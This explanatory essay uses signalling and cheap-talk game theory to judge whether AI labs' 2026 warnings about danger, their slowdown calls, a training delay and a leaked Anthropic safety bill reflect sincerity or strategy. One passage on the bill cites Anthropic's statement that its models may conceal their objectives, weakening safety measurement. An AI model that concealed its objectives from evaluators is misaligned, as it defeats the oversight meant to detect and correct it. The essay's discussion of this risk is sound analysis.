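Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A regulator wants to make its rules exactly as strict as the score. The lab wants them 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals more. If the regulator believed any exact score the lab reported, the lab would add 10 points to the true one. The regulator knows this, so it ignores exact scores.

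The lab can still say something useful. In the most informative outcome, it truthfully reports whether the score is below or above 30, and the regulator sets its strictness at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A lab whose score is exactly 30 wants a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from both options, so it has no preference between them. Labs with lower scores prefer 15 and labs with higher scores prefer 65, so none gains by lying. If the lab wanted rules 25 or more points stricter than the regulator did, nothing it said would be informative.

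Cheap talk can therefore be honest but vague. When a chief executive says the chance of disaster is 25%, an outsider may reasonably take this to mean "fairly high" and ignore the exact number.

Acts can be more convincing than words. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why employers might pay more for a degree even if students learned nothing useful. If able students find a degree easier to earn, many of them will get one and the others won't, so the degree is a sign of ability. An act is a costly signal of a motive only when it is worth doing for someone who has that motive and not for someone who doesn't.

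Suppose a six-week delay costs a lab $0.8 billion in sales, close to the rough estimate for Anthropic's delay, and earns it goodwill worth $0.5 billion. A purely commercial lab wouldn't delay, because it would be $0.3 billion worse off. A lab that also valued the extra safety at $0.5 billion would delay. But if favorable press and gratitude from Congress raised the goodwill to $1 billion, both labs would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing about either lab's motives. Praising restraint therefore makes it weaker evidence of sincerity, but may also make it more common, and most people would consider that worthwhile.

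Invented numbers can illustrate how much a warning should change a reasonable observer's view of a lab's sincerity. Among 100 sincere labs and 100 strategic ones, a lab picked at random has a 50% chance of being sincere. Suppose 90 of the sincere labs would warn of catastrophe, and 60 of the strategic ones would too, because warnings are easy to make. A lab that warns then has a 90/150, or 60%, chance of being sincere.

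Next, each of these labs can do something expensive, which 30% of sincere labs and 5% of strategic labs would do. That leaves 27 sincere labs and 3 strategic ones, so the probability that a remaining lab is sincere rises to 90%. If the act is cheap, more labs of both kinds will do it, and the table assumes 60% of sincere labs and 40% of strategic ones.

| What the lab does | Sincere labs | Strategic labs | Chance that it is sincere |
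|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Warns, then does something expensive | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Warns, then does something cheap | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| Warns, then declines to do the expensive thing | 63 | 57 | 53% |

If a lab warns of danger but doesn't make the sacrifice, the probability that it is sincere falls almost to where it was before the warning. The 69% may also be too high, because the calculation treats the warning and the sacrifice as independent evidence. A lab that warns for the sake of its image is also likely to stage a pause that gives up little.

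### Five tests of a warning

These ideas suggest five things for an outsider to check.

1. What did it cost the speaker, after subtracting any goodwill, publicity or political favour it brought?
2. Does the speaker tell different audiences the same thing? Flattering investors and frightening Congress require different stories, so a company that tells both the same one probably isn't tailoring it.
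3. Did the warning come just before a launch or a funding round? Labs launch so often now that some overlap is inevitable, so one coincidence proves little.
4. Would the proposed rule bind the speaker, and has the speaker started following it already?
5. Can outsiders check the claim? People with access to Mythos could see for themselves that it found security holes, whatever Anthropic's motive for saying so.

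Coxon wrote in his resignation posts that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible", as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If their warnings were a sales pitch, they would normally be more alarming in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but Evan Hubinger's reply to the resignation supports his account.

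### The slowdown calls of June 2026

Within about two weeks in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone could control it, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, adds that both were offering free tools to attract developers. Anthropic gave its warning in a paper called "When AI builds itself". It also suggested that a slowdown might help, but only under an enforceable deal with its rivals. Bloomberg noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

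The calls for a pause required very little of either company, since neither had to act until its rivals agreed. Neither offered to pause first or to let outsiders verify a pause.

The timing looks bad, but the launches are weaker evidence of a sales pitch than the share sales are. Anthropic was releasing a flagship model about every 46 days in that half of the year, so a random fortnight had roughly a 30% chance of including a launch, whereas a company files its first listing papers only once. There was also a good reason to publish in June. Anthropic estimated that Claude's share of the company's research work had risen from under 1% in February to 12% in May, so a paper about AI building itself was topical with or without a share sale.

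Anthropic has been more consistent, since its S-1 took much the same position on slowing down four months later. But a company acting purely for commercial reasons could easily have done the same. The June calls should barely change anyone's opinion of either lab.

### Amodei's first essay

Amodei followed the June calls with *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, urging AI companies to slow down. That month he and Altman also called for regulation and for independent tests before release. When the Associated Press asked what they had to gain, experts said the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois gave a better answer by pointing to something her company had done, its recent pause in training.

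The essay carried some political risk. President Trump had called talk of such dangers a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon and had little to gain from annoying the White House further. The damage was evidently limited, since Amodei joined other AI executives at the White House on September 29, the day their companies signed the accord.

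For two months Anthropic kept releasing flagship models, most recently Fable 5.2 in November, and didn't slow down in any way that customers could see. If it had also passed up a chance to do something expensive, an observer using the table would have put the chance that its warnings were sincere near 53%. Then Amodei announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before using new models for research. This counts in Anthropic's favour because it was following a short version of its own proposal before any law required it. But the sacrifice was small next to the company's value, so an estimate nearer 69% than 90% seems fair.

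### The bill Anthropic showed to Congress

On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is revealing mainly because, unlike the essays Amodei wrote for the public, it shows what the company asked for when it didn't expect the public to read it.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill was milder than the warnings of danger, going by The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

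The word "imminent" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement to investors that its ability to measure whether its models are safe may decline, partly because models can conceal their objectives. A government lawyer would have to prove in court a danger that the company's own researchers might be unable to detect. The evaluators, unlike Chile's car inspection stations, have no licences to lose.

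But the bill is weak evidence of a plan to shut out rivals. A company that wanted barriers would have asked for licences, which this draft leaves out. The bill looks more like an attempt to get a federal law that Anthropic could easily accept, which supports the Center for AI Safety's complaint about lobbying more than Sacks's complaint.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that, with a president who calls the risk a hoax, a weak law that passes may protect people better than a strong one that dies in committee. But that would explain a final compromise better than an opening draft, because negotiators usually start by asking for more than they expect to get. After the leak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording favoured the company, though it may have been an honest drafting error.

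### Where the tests cannot decide

A private document could show that a lab leader doesn't believe his own warnings. The leaked bill can't, because someone who truly fears extinction and someone who merely wants manageable rules could both have written it. The June calls are also inconclusive, because a lab that wants relief from the race and a lab that wants to look responsible would each propose a slowdown that depends on everyone else slowing down too.

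These tests are worst at detecting motivated reasoning. A chief executive might have feared AI for more than a decade and come to believe sincerely that the world is safest if his company stays in front, a belief that also serves his interests. He would give investors and Congress the same warning, bear the cost of a short delay, and let outside evaluators check it. He would pass nearly every test here, but his interests could still determine how far he was willing to slow down. The only sign would be his resistance to a rule that took away his company's lead, and he would sincerely believe he was resisting it for everyone's safety.
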